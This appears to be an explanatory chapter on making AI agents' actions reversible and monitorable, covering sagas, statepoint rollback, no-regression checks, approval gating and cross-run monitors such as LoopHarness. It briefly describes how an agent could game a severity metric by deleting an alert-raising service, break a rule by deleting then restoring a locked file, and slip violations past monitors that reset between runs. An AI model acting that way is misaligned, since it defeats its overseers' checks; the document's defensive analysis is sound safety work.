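### Undoing a wrong action

Some wrong actions will get past every check, perhaps because a rule was missing, so a company also needs ways to reverse them. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described *sagas*, which divide a long database job into short steps and pair each step with a *compensating action* that reverses it. If the fourth step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

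Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, combine this idea with snapshots. Their system, Planarian, runs the agent's local programs in an isolated environment and routes calls to outside services through a proxy. It can then save a *statepoint*, a version of both the local and the remote state that the agent or user can return to:

1. Planarian waits for current calls to finish and pauses the local programs.
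2. It saves their files and memory, and notes the position of the last outside call.
3. For a rollback, it compensates for all later outside calls in reverse order, then restores the local files and programs.

For a database, the proxy saves the old rows before each change and the identifiers of the affected rows after it, in the same transaction as the change. After a rollback, the agent keeps its record of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake or rely on changes that no longer exist.

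Planarian added 1% to 3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks. In a Mario game, where every move is reversible, an agent that could retry from statepoints scored 15 times as high as one that could not.

The consistency guarantee assumes that other users don't affect the parts of the service that the agent can read or change. That is often false in a shared system. If the agent raises a project's storage limit from 10 to 20 gigabytes and a manager then sets it to 30, a rollback to 10 would overwrite the manager's change. The rollback therefore needs its own commit guard, such as "restore 10 only if the limit is still 20". If the guard blocks the rollback, a person has to decide what the limit should be.

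Undo also requires a way to decide that something has gone wrong. STRATUS, a 2025 system in which several agents repair cloud services, groups their commands into transactions and undoes any transaction that leaves the services in a worse state. If μ(s) measures the severity of the problems in state s, its *no-regression* condition for each completed transaction is

μ(s_after) ≤ μ(s_before)

If nothing else changes the services, a series of repairs can't leave them in a worse state than before. This assumes that the undo works, no other program interferes during a transaction, and μ includes every harm that matters. If μ counted only alerts, an agent could meet the condition by deleting a service that kept raising them. The services can also get worse during a transaction, before the system undoes it.

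An agent that deletes a locked file has broken the rule even if it restores the file a minute later, and a job may have failed in the meantime. A company that relies on undo needs a weaker specification, such as "the agent reverses every wrong deletion within five minutes", and a way to detect wrong deletions within that time.

### Effects that nobody can undo

An agent can't take back an email that someone outside the company has read or a customer's address that a stranger has seen. It can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may refuse. In these cases, a compensating action such as an apology or a refund request is a new action that may reduce the harm.

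Planarian refuses to run any outside call that it can't compensate for. This keeps rollback reliable, but an agent that needs to send an email or pay a bill could not finish its work. Companies can often make such actions reversible for a while. For example, a storage system could mark a file as deleted and erase it only after 30 days.

Another option is to delay the effect. The agent writes its emails to an outbox, and the software sends them once the whole task has passed its checks. Atomix, a 2026 system for running agents' tool calls as transactions, delays the effects that can wait and compensates for the others if the agent abandons an attempt. But a delay gives outside systems more time to change, so the software has to recheck the conditions before it sends the emails. Some effects can't wait because the agent needs the result, such as a booking reference, for its next step.

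A person can approve the remaining actions if there are few enough. An agent that makes 10,000 deletions a month would need about one approval a minute from someone working full time, and that person would probably stop reading the requests carefully. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that are both harmful if wrong and impossible to reverse.

Reversible actions still need checks. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that clicks an email field while a cookie banner covers the page. The click does no damage, but it also has no effect, so every later step works on an unchanged page. The system therefore checks reversible clicks too, because there may be no way to undo the result later.

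### When every run passes but the total is wrong

Some agents work in a loop for days, finding tasks, carrying them out and saving notes for the next run. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking each run separately can miss violations that build up across runs, because most monitors reset each time.

This is consistent with the induction behind runtime monitors, which works only if the monitor keeps the whole history that a rule refers to. For example, a company might let its agent delete at most 100 of a project's files without a manager's approval. If the monitor restarts its count with each run, twenty runs could each delete 90 files and pass, and the project would lose 1,800 files.

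Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a monitor's observations are statistically the same in harmful and harmless series of runs, it must raise alarms equally often in both. To catch 95% of the harmful series, it would also have to stop 95% of the harmless ones. A more capable monitor would have the same problem, for the same reason that a perfect model can't distinguish two live states that produce the same observation. The monitor needs other evidence, such as a count kept across runs.

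Small failure rates add up over many runs, as they do over many actions, but perhaps more slowly than they would if failures were independent. In tests with deliberate attacks, a safeguard that reset after each run failed in 2.9% of five-run series and in 6.2% of both ten-run and twenty-run series. If failures were independent and occurred at a constant rate, 2.9% over five runs would imply about 11% over twenty.

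Their own system, LoopHarness, keeps its records between runs and limits the number of unauthorised actions that can't be undone. It counts those that break its written rules, stops the loop when the count reaches a budget B, and refers the matter to a person. It also has a model look for unauthorised actions that the rules allow. If an iteration of the loop can contain at most m irreversible actions, and the model catches an iteration with a hidden violation with probability at least δ, then over a series of any length

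expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions ≤ (B + m − 1) + m/δ

The first part holds because the count can be at most B − 1 before the last batch of up to m actions. The second holds because, on average, the loop goes through at most 1/δ iterations with hidden violations before the model catches one. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 4 + 4 = 8. The first part doesn't depend on a model, but it requires that every irreversible action pass through LoopHarness and that the count never go down. The second part requires a detection rate that holds in every situation, which is hard to establish by testing.

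In tests of violations visible only in records outside the individual run, 0.1% of violations succeeded with LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% with the alternatives. LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks. The researchers designed each type of violation to test a particular component, so the results don't show how well LoopHarness would handle other types.

LoopHarness also keeps its risk score from falling after certain violations. If the score fell over time, the agent could resume a risky action after a period without violations, even though nobody had investigated the problem. But a score that never falls can permanently block legitimate work. In a test of this situation, the agent fully completed 0.0% of tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that LoopHarness needs a way for an authorised person to clear a specific warning, which it does not yet have.
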